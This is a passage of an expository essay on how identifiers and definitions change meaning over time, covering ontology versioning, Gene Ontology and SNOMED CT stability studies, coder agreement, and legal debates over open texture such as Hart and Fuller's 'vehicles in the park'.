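Creating a new identifier whenever a definition changes keeps the old identifier's meaning fixed. The specification of RDF Schema, an early language for writing Web vocabularies, recommended this for every change to a vocabulary. Klein and Fensel report that the maintainers of Dublin Core, a set of terms that libraries use to describe documents, gave a new version a new URI even though they had only stated their definitions more precisely. Librarians then had several URIs for equivalent concepts. After much annoyance, the steering committee settled on one URI for all versions.

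A publisher who changes a term's definition but keeps its identifier risks changing what other people's data and rules mean. Replacing the identifier splits the data, because a search for the new one will miss everything filed under the old one. People don't face this choice in the same way with ordinary words. In a 2008 message to a W3C mailing list, Michael Uschold gave the example of "planet", which astronomers had recently redefined to exclude Pluto. He thought people could go on using the word, as they wanted to, provided that the new definition had its own URI. Older and newer programs could then use different definitions without interfering with each other, and a link between the two URIs would let programs that needed both relate them.

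Klein and Fensel proposed a compromise in which only some edits produce a new identifier. They would number ontologies like software, with a minor number for backward-compatible additions and a major number for incompatible changes. Concepts whose identifiers differ only in the minor number would count as equivalent. Data should cite the lowest version that contains everything they use. If version 1.1 added concept D and version 1.2 added concept E, a page that uses D but not E should cite 1.1, even if its author was working from 1.2.

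The scheme requires someone to judge whether an edit has changed a concept or only described it better. *Ontology versioning and change detection on the Web*, a follow-up paper by Klein, Fensel and colleagues, calls the first a conceptual change and the second an explication change. Adding a "fuel type" property to the class Car, for instance, is an explication change because it describes cars more fully without altering which things are cars. The paper states that software cannot tell the two kinds of change apart, because the difference depends on what the engineer intended.

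In the park example, the city adds the axiom that every electric scooter is a vehicle. This is an explication change if the council always meant the ban to cover scooters, and a conceptual change if the council has changed its mind. The edited file is the same either way, so to be safe, Klein and colleagues give the ontology a new identifier after any change to its logical definitions. They keep the old one only when an edit improves the wording without changing the concept.

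### What the remedies record

Ontology publishers now have several ways to distinguish versions, and biomedical publishers use them most systematically. OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language, lets a publisher give an ontology one identifier that leads to the latest release and another, called a version IRI, for each particular release. (An IRI is a URI that may also contain non-Latin characters.) Version IRIs are compulsory under the versioning principle of the OBO Foundry, a community of biomedical ontology developers who follow common rules. Members must keep every official release permanently available and unaltered, and correct any errors in the next release. A researcher who used the 6 November 2009 release of the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations can therefore cite that exact file, and anyone can retrieve it.

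However, a version IRI identifies a whole file, and the terms inside usually have identifiers with no date. A record that contains only a term's identifier could have come from any release. Even when the release is known, someone has to compare the files to find out which terms have changed since.

The OBO Foundry's principle on stability of term meaning requires each individual term to always denote the same things. The Foundry announced the principle's formal approval in its June 2025 newsletter (OBO Foundry, 2025). If a new definition would substantially change what a term denotes, developers must create a new term with a new identifier instead of redefining the old one. They may also need to retire the old term, for example if research shows that the thing it was supposed to denote does not exist, or if so many people have misused the term that it is beyond repair.

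To retire a term, ontology editors put "obsolete" in front of its label, delete its axioms, and remove or replace the term wherever the ontology uses it. They keep the identifier and the written definition so that a person who finds the term in an old record can still look it up. They should also point to a replacement. *Keep terms up-to-date*, from the Cell Ontology, a catalogue of cell types, distinguishes "term replaced by", which means that software can safely move old records to the new term, from "consider", which lists candidates for a person to choose from.

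Users get some warning of changes. Under the OBO Foundry's notification principle, developers should publish changes at least seven days before the release that contains them. The Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do, has an email template for proposing to retire a term, reproduced in the Ontology Development Kit documentation. The email includes the reason and the number of existing records that use the term, and allows a week for objections, or longer if many records need changing.

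Applying the stability principle depends on what "substantially" means. The OBO Foundry lets the developers who own an identifier decide case by case what counts as a minor change, though they must take users' feedback into account. Its own example is an easy case. A phosphoprotein is a protein with a phosphate group attached to at least one of its building blocks. If a study discovers 2,000 more phosphoproteins, the term needs no change, because these proteins already met the definition. The park's developers could not apply this test to the scooter. To tell whether the axiom changes what park:Vehicle denotes, they would have to know whether it already denoted scooters, which the city had left open.

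SNOMED CT, a terminology of clinical codes that the National Health Service in England uses for patient records, also retires concepts. According to the *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet v1.0*, a retired concept loses its parents and children in the hierarchy. Two lists record why the editors retired it and which active concepts might replace it. Software that relies on the hierarchy has to consult these lists. Otherwise, a rule about all infections will stop covering patients whose records contain a retired code for a particular infection, because the hierarchy no longer classifies that code as an infection.

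Editors retire some concepts because they were ambiguous from the start. SNOMED International's *Ambiguous Concept*, guidance from the organisation that maintains the terminology, tells editors to identify every possible meaning and link the old concept to at least two new ones as "possibly equivalent". Suppose an old code could have meant either an allergy to a drug or an ordinary side effect of it. The links record both possibilities, and clinicians can choose the correct concept from now on. But the links cannot show which one a doctor meant when entering the code for a particular patient ten years ago, and someone applying a rule against prescribing drugs to which a patient is allergic would need to know that.

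Change logs and mappings fill some of the gaps. A log lists operations, such as adding concept A or deleting concept C, but Klein and colleagues point out that it does not supply the relations between old and new concepts. A mapping states those relations, for example that the new University includes the old one. They designed a tool called OntoView to help engineers record both. It compares two versions of an ontology and asks the engineer to specify how the changed concepts relate. It can also highlight definitions that depend on something that changed, such as the definition of Mother when someone changes the property "has child".

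None of these records covers a change in how people use a term when nobody has edited the file. Klein and colleagues mention that a concept could in theory change while its specification stays the same, and say this usually means the designer has modelled it badly. That seems unfair for terms like "vehicle" or "high risk", whose definitions will leave cases open however carefully someone writes them. If the wardens gradually start turning skateboards away, the log won't record it and the version number won't change.

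### The Gene Ontology over two decades

The Gene Ontology is the best place to measure the effects of these changes, because it is old, widely used and well archived. It combines an ontology of more than 40,000 terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of cells with a set of annotations, each linking a gene or its product to a term. Most annotations come from software and the rest from curators who read the scientific literature.

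Gene Ontology terms have changed while their identifiers stayed the same. In *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014), Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, who worked on the annotations, describe the history of GO:0006915, the term for a form of programmed cell death. Editors had changed it 54 times. Most edits were trivial, such as new synonyms, but some refined the definition to clarify its scope, and editors also changed the label from "apoptosis" to "apoptotic process".

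Removing a single axiom can also eliminate many annotations. The ontology used to have a link implying that any protein with a certain DNA-binding activity takes part in transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. Experts decided this was not always true, and when the editors removed the link in November 2011, about 2,500 annotations to the transcription term disappeared. Huntley and colleagues warn against assuming that every disappearance corrects an error, since curators often replace an accurate annotation with a more specific one. Some losses have nothing to do with biology. Also in November 2011, an update to a table of identifiers removed about 20,000 annotations of rat proteins.

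In *Assessing identity, redundancy and confounds in Gene Ontology annotations over time*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) tested whether a gene's annotations in one edition resembled its own annotations in another more closely than they resembled any other gene's. From one month to the next, 3 percent of genes failed this test, and after two years 20 percent did. If a random 3 percent of genes had changed permanently each month, about 52 percent would have failed after two years, so many of the monthly changes must have been reversed or affected the same genes repeatedly.

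Biologists mostly use the Gene Ontology for enrichment analysis. An experiment gives them a list of genes that are, say, unusually active in patients with influenza. A program counts how many genes on the list are annotated with each term and compares that count with the number expected by chance. Terms with clearly more genes than expected are called "enriched", and they suggest which biological processes the disease involves. The ontology's terms and annotations change over time, even though the list of genes from an experiment does not.

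In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) ran gene lists from 104 analyses covering 92 diseases through yearly versions from 2004 to 2015. They measured agreement between two results by dividing the number of terms in both by the number in either, so 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. When they varied only the ontology and kept the 2015 annotations, the median agreement between the 2004 version and the latest one was 0.27. When they varied only the annotations, median agreement with the latest version was at or below 0.1 for every version up to 2010.

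This happened with influenza. Scientists have known since 1981 that the body produces a signalling protein, interferon-gamma, in response to the virus, but the ontology had no term for the response to this protein until March 2008. Up to 2011, curators had annotated only 15 genes with the new term, and two of them were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. With roughly 20,000 human genes, about 0.7 of the 15 would appear on a list of that length by chance, so two was too few to be significant. By 2012 curators had annotated 87 genes, probably because the 2009 pandemic had led to more research, and the term became significant. A biologist who ran the analysis earlier would have missed this well-known response to the virus.

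This is a failure of coverage more than of meaning. The ontology at first had no such term and then had too few records attached to it, but the identifier's meaning did not change. Most of the instability that Tomczak and colleagues found may also come from gaps in coverage, since the ontology grew from about 16,000 terms to about 41,000 over the period. Growth also automatically lowers their agreement score. The influenza list had four significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015, so the score could not have exceeded 4 divided by 112, or about 0.036, even if all four had survived. The score also counts a term replaced by a close relative as a mismatch.

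Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*, took 2,573 published gene lists, reconstructed each analysis as it would have looked at the time of publication, and repeated it with the January 2018 edition of the Gene Ontology. They called a list stable if its two results resembled each other more than did 95 percent of pairs taken from unrelated experiments. By this standard, 53 percent of the lists were stable. The share was 71 percent for lists up to ten years old and 38 percent for those between twelve and sixteen years old.

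Jacobson and colleagues describe their findings as more optimistic than Tomczak's, and they are, but the standard is low. To pass, a list's results had to be clearly more similar to its own earlier results than to those of any other experiment, and an overlap of only 1 percent could be enough. Nearly half of the lists did not pass.

Users seem to have been largely unaware of the problem. DAVID, an enrichment tool with more than 32,000 citations by 2018, went almost seven years without updating its annotations, and Jacobson and colleagues were struck by the lack of outcry. During that time, two laboratories could have analysed the same genes with the same Gene Ontology identifiers and got different answers because only one used DAVID. Tomczak and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact versions they used and publish their gene lists so that others can repeat the analysis, which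 the identifiers alone would not allow.

Newer versions of an ontology may also give better results, which freezing it would prevent. Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues followed one well-understood result through successive versions in *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation* (2013). Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, grows many new blood vessels, so the term for blood vessel growth should be unusually common among its active genes. With the 2007 version, the probability of getting such a surplus by chance was 0.024, which is weak evidence. With the 2012 version, it was about one in 100 million.

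### Two clinicians and one patient

Even when they use the same release of an ontology, two trained people may choose different codes for the same patient. Medical researchers have unusually direct evidence of how often this happens, because they can give several coders the same text.

In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer sent 319 questions and answers from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies to three companies that sell coding services, and asked each to code the core concepts in SNOMED CT. They found no significant agreement among the companies, even under what they call a very liberal definition. *CUILESS2016*, a later project on coding clinical text, reports that all three companies agreed on 33 percent of items, and the two that agreed most often did so on 44 percent.

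Some of these differences might have been superficial, since SNOMED CT lets companies express the same idea either with one ready-made code or with a combination of simpler ones. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts* (2008) by having a computer use the ontology's axioms to work out which of the mismatched codes were logically equivalent. Accounting for these equivalences did not make the data acceptably comparable, because the coders had mostly chosen expressions that differed in meaning.

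Physicians did somewhat better in a 2006 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, summarised in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*. Three physicians coded the same material using two programs for searching the terminology. All three agreed on 44 percent of items with one program and 53 percent with the other. The physicians and the codes were the same, so the design of the search program seems to have affected which identifiers they chose.

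*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) is the latest and most encouraging of these studies. It used lists of diagnoses from 100 letters by rheumatologists at a hospital in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists independently coded the same 291 lines, following written guidelines. Their codes matched exactly in 73 percent of cases. They matched in 82 percent of cases when each rheumatologist needed only one code for a line, but in only 8 percent when a line described several conditions. Most mismatches were close. In 95 percent of all cases, the two choices were within three steps of each other in the hierarchy, each step being a move to a slightly broader or narrower concept.

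A panel of clinicians then judged the codes for 102 of the lines and rated 98 percent of the rheumatologists' choices as good or acceptable. The two coders sat on the panel, which may have made it lenient. Even so, the contrast with the 73 percent suggests that many of the disagreements were between two reasonable codes. Either would serve a doctor reading the record, but a rule that depends on the code can give different results for each. One of the few choices the panel rejected was "disorder of colon" for a patient with mild colitis, an inflammation of the colon. That code is only one step from the right one, but a program can infer that colitis is a disorder of the colon and not the reverse, so a rule about patients with colitis would miss this patient.

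Del-Pinto and colleagues gave the same lines to a commercial coding program. It matched the panel's agreed codes exactly in 62 percent of cases, against an average of 78 percent for the two rheumatologists, and the panel found 88 percent of its codes good or acceptable. It made some errors that no cardiologist would make. In a note about a heart attack and blocked arteries, it coded the abbreviation "RAD" as reactive airway disease, a breathing problem. Sometimes it did better than a person, as when it coded the mild colitis correctly. The program was a specialised tagger, not a general language model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the leading language models of 2026 would achieve. But the rheumatologists' mismatches limit what any coder could score, since one that agreed perfectly with the first would have disagreed with the second on about a quarter of the lines.

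### Where shared codes work well

The Gene Ontology has still been one of the most successful ontologies anyone has built. By late 2013 it had over 200 million annotations, according to Huntley and colleagues, and for about 31 million proteins the only annotations came from software that had transferred knowledge from better-studied ones. Researchers who study zebrafish can search for a process and find the relevant genes in mice and people, even though specialists on each species use different words. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025) describes how the founders put practical use before logical rigour, which may partly explain this success. Because they did not wait for perfect definitions, the vocabulary grew quickly, but with some confusion. For instance, the list of molecular functions contained the term "structural molecule", which is a thing and not a function.

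It also helps that many biological terms are like "water" rather than "vehicle", because an experiment can settle whether a protein has a phosphate group. Experiments can also show that a definition was poor, so edits tend to be ones that most users accept. Dutch professional colleges, by contrast, became universities in name because a government decided so, and another government could have decided otherwise.

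The Gene Ontology's maintainers can also check many annotations against undisputed facts, such as which species a protein comes from. In 2010 they began adding axioms that restrict terms to certain groups of organisms, so that "flower development", for example, applies only to flowering plants. The first run found about 1.6 million wrong annotations, which they corrected. The check worked because each protein's species was already on record and did not depend on how anyone read the term. A city could use vehicle registrations in a similar way. An axiom that every registered car is a vehicle would help it identify gates that had let registered cars in, but would not help with skateboards, which have no registration.

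Shared working habits also matter. The two rheumatologists had the same specialty, hospital and guidelines, while the three companies worked separately, following brief instructions. Their tasks were too different to compare directly, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018), six medical experts coded 602 items from clinical trials and agreed more when a website suggested codes that other experts had used. The suggestions gave the coders a common record of earlier choices without changing the definitions.

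How exact a code needs to be depends on its use. Del-Pinto and colleagues note that a researcher who wants every patient with any form of arthritis can use a code that is slightly too broad or too narrow, but a department looking for one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis needs an exact one. Similarly, a few doubtful annotations will rarely change the result of an enrichment analysis, because it draws on hundreds of genes. A prohibition, however, applies to one case at a time, so a single doubtful code can produce the wrong verdict.

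## Why do legal definitions leave cases open?

Legislators often define the words a prohibition depends on, yet courts still have to decide cases that the definitions do not settle. Careless drafting explains some of these cases, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even a careful definition of a word for ordinary things leaves possible cases undecided.

### Cats, gold and mothers

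Waismann's example was the statement that there is a cat next door. Suppose someone goes to look, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr, but it later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. It is then unclear whether the animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define this idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity*: a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. Further study of the animal might explain how it revived, but would not settle whether to call it a cat, because English speakers have never agreed on what to call such a creature.

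Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people hesitate over cases they meet all the time, and a more exact rule can remove the hesitation. People could agree, for instance, to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Ambiguity is different from both. "Bat" has two established meanings, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which one they mean.

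A word can have open texture even if it has a single meaning and nobody finds it vague. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". People used to take for granted that the woman who produced the egg also gave birth, and usually she brought up the child as well. Once medicine made it possible for three different women to do these things, the old use of the word did not determine which of them was the mother. People coined new terms, such as "gestational mother", but they could also have decided which woman counted as the mother, or let the word have several senses. Shapiro and Roberts think some open texture can remain whichever option a community chooses.

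Philosophers disagree about whether scientific terms have open texture. Waismann thought that "gold" did, since a substance might one day pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Many now reject his view, because they think of gold as Putnam thought of water, as something whose boundaries scientists can discover. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they find it intuitively plausible that words for artefacts, such as "car" and "table", have open texture.

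*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains why adding more conditions to a definition still leaves cases open. To define an empirical term is to describe the situations in which people should use it, and a description of a situation can always include further details. Ogleznev takes an example from the legal philosopher Brian Bix, who considered defining a vehicle as a mechanical device that transports people or cargo, makes noise and pollutes the air. This definition covers motorcycles and excludes prams. But an electric car is quiet and has no exhaust, and almost everyone would change the definition rather than conclude that the car is not a vehicle. According to Waismann, mathematics is an exception. A rule that generates the natural numbers one after another defines them completely, so nobody will discover a number that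 the definition fails to classify.

### Hart's core and penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that if people are to regulate behaviour with general words, the words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others.

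Hart was answering the American legal realists, some of whom thought that legal rules left judges free to decide almost anything. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart thought the realists had taken difficult appeals to be typical of the law. Most applications of a rule never reach a court. Schauer gives the example of a family driving a pickup truck to a picnic who see the "No Vehicles in the Park" sign and turn around.

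Hart thought that deduction cannot decide cases in the penumbra. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", he wrote, because it only shows what follows from a given interpretation of a term. The reasoning program for the park ontology has the same limitation. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding the case of the roller skates, and Hart thought a judge should do so in light of the rule's social aims.

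He also described a bad way to avoid this responsibility. A judge thinks of an ordinary car and picks out three features: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. The judge then treats these as the necessary and sufficient conditions for being a vehicle in every context. Gruber recommends this form of definition for ontologies, and it gives definite answers. Under it, an electric toy car is a vehicle, but bicycles and aeroplanes are not. The judge has not asked whether those answers are sensible for a rule about a park, or for any other rule.

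Later writers have often overstated how much Hart's penumbra and Waismann's open texture overlap. The drafter of the park rule already knows that bicycles and roller skates exist and could list them, so Schauer treats them as cases of vagueness. For open texture he prefers the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that meets every known criterion for goldfinches and then explodes. Someone drafting a statute about goldfinches could not be expected to provide for this. Schauer thinks Hart encouraged confusion between the two by writing of "vagueness or 'open texture'" in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

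Other rules have no obvious core. Montana once required drivers to travel at a speed that was "reasonable" and "prudent", and many jurisdictions require judges to decide custody according to the "best interests" of the child. A speed limit can replace "reasonable" with a number, but it is harder to see what could replace "best interests", or "fair" in a rule for an AI system.

### The truck on the pedestal

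Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, denied that words had a core meaning that applied regardless of a rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. If "vehicle" has a core meaning, the truck ought to fall within it, yet it seems odd to say that a rule against vehicles forbids the memorial.

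Fuller's objection also covers the easy cases. People readily exclude a noisy car from the park, and Hart took this to show that the word "vehicle" is enough to settle the case. Fuller thought they were relying on the rule's purpose without noticing. A noisy car would defeat that purpose whether it is to preserve quiet or to protect pedestrians, so nobody needs to ask which it is.

Fuller gave a similar example about a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who is sitting upright and snoring while he waits for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. A judge who fined the second man and released the first would be reversing what the word "sleep" suggests, but Fuller did not think that such a judge would be unfaithful to the law. Schauer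 finds this a better example than the truck, because one can argue that an immobilised truck has stopped being a vehicle, whereas the passenger was certainly asleep.

Fuller also considered the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...." If the next words are "the head nurse", the improvements are presumably in patients' health, and if they are "the Town Planning Authority", they are changes to land or buildings. An ontology would handle this difficulty well, since it could give the two meanings different identifiers. It would help less with Fuller's next question, whether a hideous house that lowers the value of its land counts as an improvement.

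Reading a statute by its purpose can also lead a judge astray, as Fuller showed in an objection to his own view. Suppose a statute bans the sale of absinthe to promote health. A judge who believes that absinthe is good for people could conclude that the statute, read in light of its purpose, requires everyone to sell and drink it. Fuller answered that a statute's structure and its relation to other rules limit what a judge may do with it, but he admitted that this structure has a penumbra too.

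### Why a rule might bind where its purpose does not

Schauer first replies to Fuller that if words had meaning only in the context of a particular use, people could not understand sentences they had never heard before. Schauer, an American lawyer, says he can understand far more on first reading a New Zealand statute about corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than on first reading a French provision about freedom of expression, which he knows much more about. The memorial example also depends on general conventions of language. The truck is puzzling because it is a vehicle, whereas nobody would have thought the rule relevant if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies.

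On this view, Fuller's truck and Austin's goldfinch present different problems. A law about goldfinches becomes uncertain when the bird explodes because people no longer know what to call it. With the truck, they know which word applies but are unsure whether to follow the rule when it produces a silly result. Schauer describes cases like the truck as possible examples of *legal* open texture. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The plain words of New York's statute on wills entitled him to inherit, so a better definition of "will" or "inherit" would not have helped.

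But courts sometimes enforce a rule's text even when the result is bad. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), which Schauer cites, a statute required people to file a document "prior to December 31". One party argued that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st, but the Supreme Court enforced the words as written. Schauer thinks a legal system may have good reason to accept such results, because the alternative is to let judges, officials and police officers change a rule whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they can improve it. For example, a park warden who is allowed to admit the truck because it is harmless might also admit a motorist who looks careful.

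*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) gives further arguments for following the text, drawn partly from Schauer's earlier work. Reading a rule takes less time and effort than working out the best result in each case, and officials who only read it may make fewer mistakes overall. Following the text also lets citizens who disagree about morality predict what will happen to them. These arguments work best when the text is reasonably clear, and they do not show how to classify the skateboard.

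In 1983, Hart conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose, or its author's intention, to separate the core from the penumbra. As Schauer reads them, the remaining disagreement between Hart and Fuller is whether a system must do this to count as law, as Fuller held, or may choose to, as Hart held. If Hart is right, a definition of "vehicle" cannot determine on its own whether the memorial truck may stay. Two gates using the same definition would still treat the truck differently if the north gate followed the rule's words and the south gate its purpose, so the city would have to specify which to follow.

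### A stolen aeroplane

Schauer says Hart almost certainly took his example from a real case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had transported a plane from Illinois to Oklahoma knowing that it was stolen. A lower court had sentenced him to three years in prison under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, which made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines.

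The Act defined "motor vehicle" to include "an automobile, automobile truck, automobile wagon, motor cycle" and any other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so whether the definition covered it depended on whether it was a "vehicle", a word the definition used without explaining.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, held that the Act did not apply to aircraft. He reasoned that "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests a thing moving on land, as do the examples in the Act's list. He also pointed to a general definition for federal statutes, now in section 4 of Title 1 of the United States Code, under which "vehicle" includes every contrivance that people can use for transportation on land. The government suggested that Congress had intended this definition to enlarge the word's meaning, not to restrict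 it. The same argument could arise over the park ontology's axiom that every car is a vehicle.

*McBoyle* is not a pure example of open texture, because aeroplanes were well known when Congress passed the Act in 1919, and the drafters could have mentioned them but did not. Congress extended the Act to aircraft in 1945. The present version limits motor vehicles to those designed for running on land, and it defines an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight. This wording settles many cases involving machines that nobody has built yet. But a court would still have to decide whether the Act covers a stolen hovercraft, which travels over land on a cushion of air.

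Drafters can try to cover everything, as they did in the general definition in Title 1. If the city adopted that definition for the park, skateboards and roller skates would clearly be vehicles, since people can use them for transport on land. So would prams, wheelchairs and Fuller's truck. The city would have fewer doubtful cases, but it would ban things that it presumably wants to allow. It could add an exception for wheelchairs, but the wardens would then have to decide whether a mobility scooter is a wheelchair.

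### What readers do with text and purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions about rules, and Struchiner and colleagues tested whether other people share them. In one of their four studies, 200 volunteers read about rules against shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and mobile phones in class. The researchers varied whether a person's action went against the wording of the rule, its purpose, both or neither, and asked the volunteers whether the person had violated the rule.

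| What the action broke | Estimated share who saw a violation |
|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 93% |
| Wording only | 62% |
| Purpose only | 22% |
| Neither | 4% |

Wording clearly mattered more than purpose, which favours Hart, and the pattern was much the same among participants with legal training. But 62 percent is far from agreement. Well over a third of readers thought that someone could break the words of a rule without violating it, even though the study stated both the rule and its purpose.

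The park rule was the only one of the four that did not fit the pattern. The action meant to be a clear violation of only its wording involved a toy car, which Hart had put in the penumbra. Most participants did not think that anyone had brought a vehicle into the park.

Another of the studies used a restaurant's ban on dogs, intended to stop them from bothering customers. About 90 percent of the people who read about a quiet dog in a handbag said its owner had broken the rule, compared with 27 percent for a robot dog, which participants considered much more of a nuisance. Participants split almost evenly on a guide dog, with 48 percent seeing a violation. Everyone agreed that a guide dog was a dog, so a better definition of "dog" would not have resolved the disagreement.

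The text of a rule did not always outweigh its purpose. In the last study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. When the researchers did not also ask whether the person was morally to blame, actions that broke only the wording and actions that broke only the purpose had nearly the same average scores, 3.46 and 3.54. When they did ask about blame, the averages were 4.58 for wording and 3.45 for purpose. Perhaps people who have no other way to express disapproval, or to excuse someone, do it through their answer about the rule. Struchiner and colleagues leave open whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule or whether moral feelings interfere with a concept that is really about the text. A small change in the questions can therefore look like a difference in how two interpreters understand the rule.

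These studies were mostly about whether someone had broken a rule. *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a stated purpose changes what people take the words themselves to cover. Each of 200 people recruited online was given twelve rules, such as "No electronic devices are allowed in the theater". For each rule, they looked at pictures of twelve objects and selected those that would violate it (or, for some rules, satisfy it). Sometimes they saw the rule alone, and sometimes they first read that the theatre's managers were worried about light, noise or illegal recordings.

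The purpose affected how often people selected some objects. They were more likely to select a torch if the managers were worried about light, and a portable stereo if the managers were worried about noise. But almost nobody selected a candle, even when the concern was light, and people selected a tablet computer about equally often whatever the purpose was. Across all twelve rules, selection rates varied little for about 72 percent of the objects.

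Waldon and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts whether people count an object as an electronic device from how far they consider it one in general and how far it has the feature that worries the managers. The best fit put about three-quarters of the weight on the general category. Taking purpose into account raised the correlation between the model's predictions and people's choices only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92, but it made much more difference for the objects whose selection rates varied most.

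Hart could cite the tablet and the candle as evidence that a word clearly covers some things and clearly excludes others. The portable stereo fits his view less well. People rated it as an electronic device with almost no hesitation when they had no rule to apply, but many of them excluded it when the rule was about light. They may have thought it was an electronic device that the rule was not meant to cover. Waldon and colleagues think this explains only part of the result, and that the boundary of "electronic device" itself shifts with the rule's purpose. If so, a rule's text and purpose are not fully separate, and two readers who assume different purposes may apply the same word to different things. An ontology that defines the word but leaves out the purpose would not prevent this.

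### A program for the park

Alexander Silverman, who wrote about artificial intelligence and legal reasoning, described a small program that uses rules and frames to apply the park ordinance. A frame is a record for a kind of thing, with slots for its typical features. The program applies rules to the contents of these slots to reach a verdict. A narrower frame such as "truck" can inherit features from a broader one such as "vehicle", and an ontology organises its concepts in a similar way.

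Silverman found that the program needed extensive definitions to produce even the simplest results. It could not handle Fuller's memorial, a truck on a pedestal, because the truck has the wheels, engine and seats of any other truck and the program had no way to distinguish a statue from an ordinary vehicle. A programmer could add a slot for monuments, and Silverman accepted that more sophisticated systems avoid some of these problems. But the new slot would need a definition too, and the programmer would have to decide whether a vintage bus is a monument if volunteers drive it round the park once a year. Silverman thought that people can make some concepts definite only by applying them to particular cases, and that they often have to use other vague concepts to do it.

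### How far can a definition go?

Definitions can still shrink the penumbra a great deal, particularly if drafters are willing to accept a few bad results. The amendment after *McBoyle* settled how the law treats stolen aircraft, and a numerical speed limit removes nearly all doubt about what speed is legal. The city could similarly ban anything that has to carry a number plate. That rule would let in some machines the city might prefer to keep out, but drivers, wardens and programs could all apply it in almost the same way.

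To show in advance that a definition has abolished the penumbra, the city would have to check it against everything that could ever arrive at the gate, including machines that nobody has invented, and then do the same for every term in the definition. A default rule does not remove the problem. If the city lists the prohibited things and lets everything else enter, every object has a status, but someone still has to decide whether a pedal-powered cabin with four wheels is a "car" on the list. A heavy delivery robot will also get in because nobody thought to list it.

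Waismann may have claimed more than this argument supports. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Even if nobody can rule out a future doubt about how to apply a word, the word's meaning may still be complete now, so some definitions might leave nothing open. The criticism matters to philosophers of language, but it would not help the city much, because the city could not tell beforehand whether its own definition was one of these. It would still need a person or court with the authority to rule on new cases, and a way to make sure that both gates follow the ruling.

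## What happens when a rule is translated into a fixed formal vocabulary?

Suppose the city appoints an official to rule on doubtful cases, then asks a programmer to put the park rule into software. The programmer first chooses predicates, the basic properties the program can record about a thing, and gives each a type, such as yes-or-no, number or date. The programmer then writes the rule in terms of those predicates. When something arrives at the gate, a person or another program determines which predicates apply to it, and a reasoning program called a solver works out the verdict.

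Two competent programmers might encode a ban on vehicles differently. One uses a single predicate, isVehicle, and writes "if isVehicle, then barred". The other finds "vehicle" too vague and writes "if hasMotor and carriesPeople, then barred". Both encodings keep out cars. The second also keeps out a visitor in an electric wheelchair and lets in a cyclist, whereas the first leaves both decisions to whoever fills in isVehicle at the gate. The second programmer has made the rule easier to apply by settling a policy question, perhaps without the city's knowledge.

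Once the entries are in place, any correct solver will return the same verdict, even if one of the entries is false. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* describes a system in which a language model helps supply the facts and a solver reasons from them. The wording of the statements given to the model affects how accurate the results are, but the logical guarantees hold regardless, because they depend only on the structure of the formulas.

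### A program that left the hard words to its user

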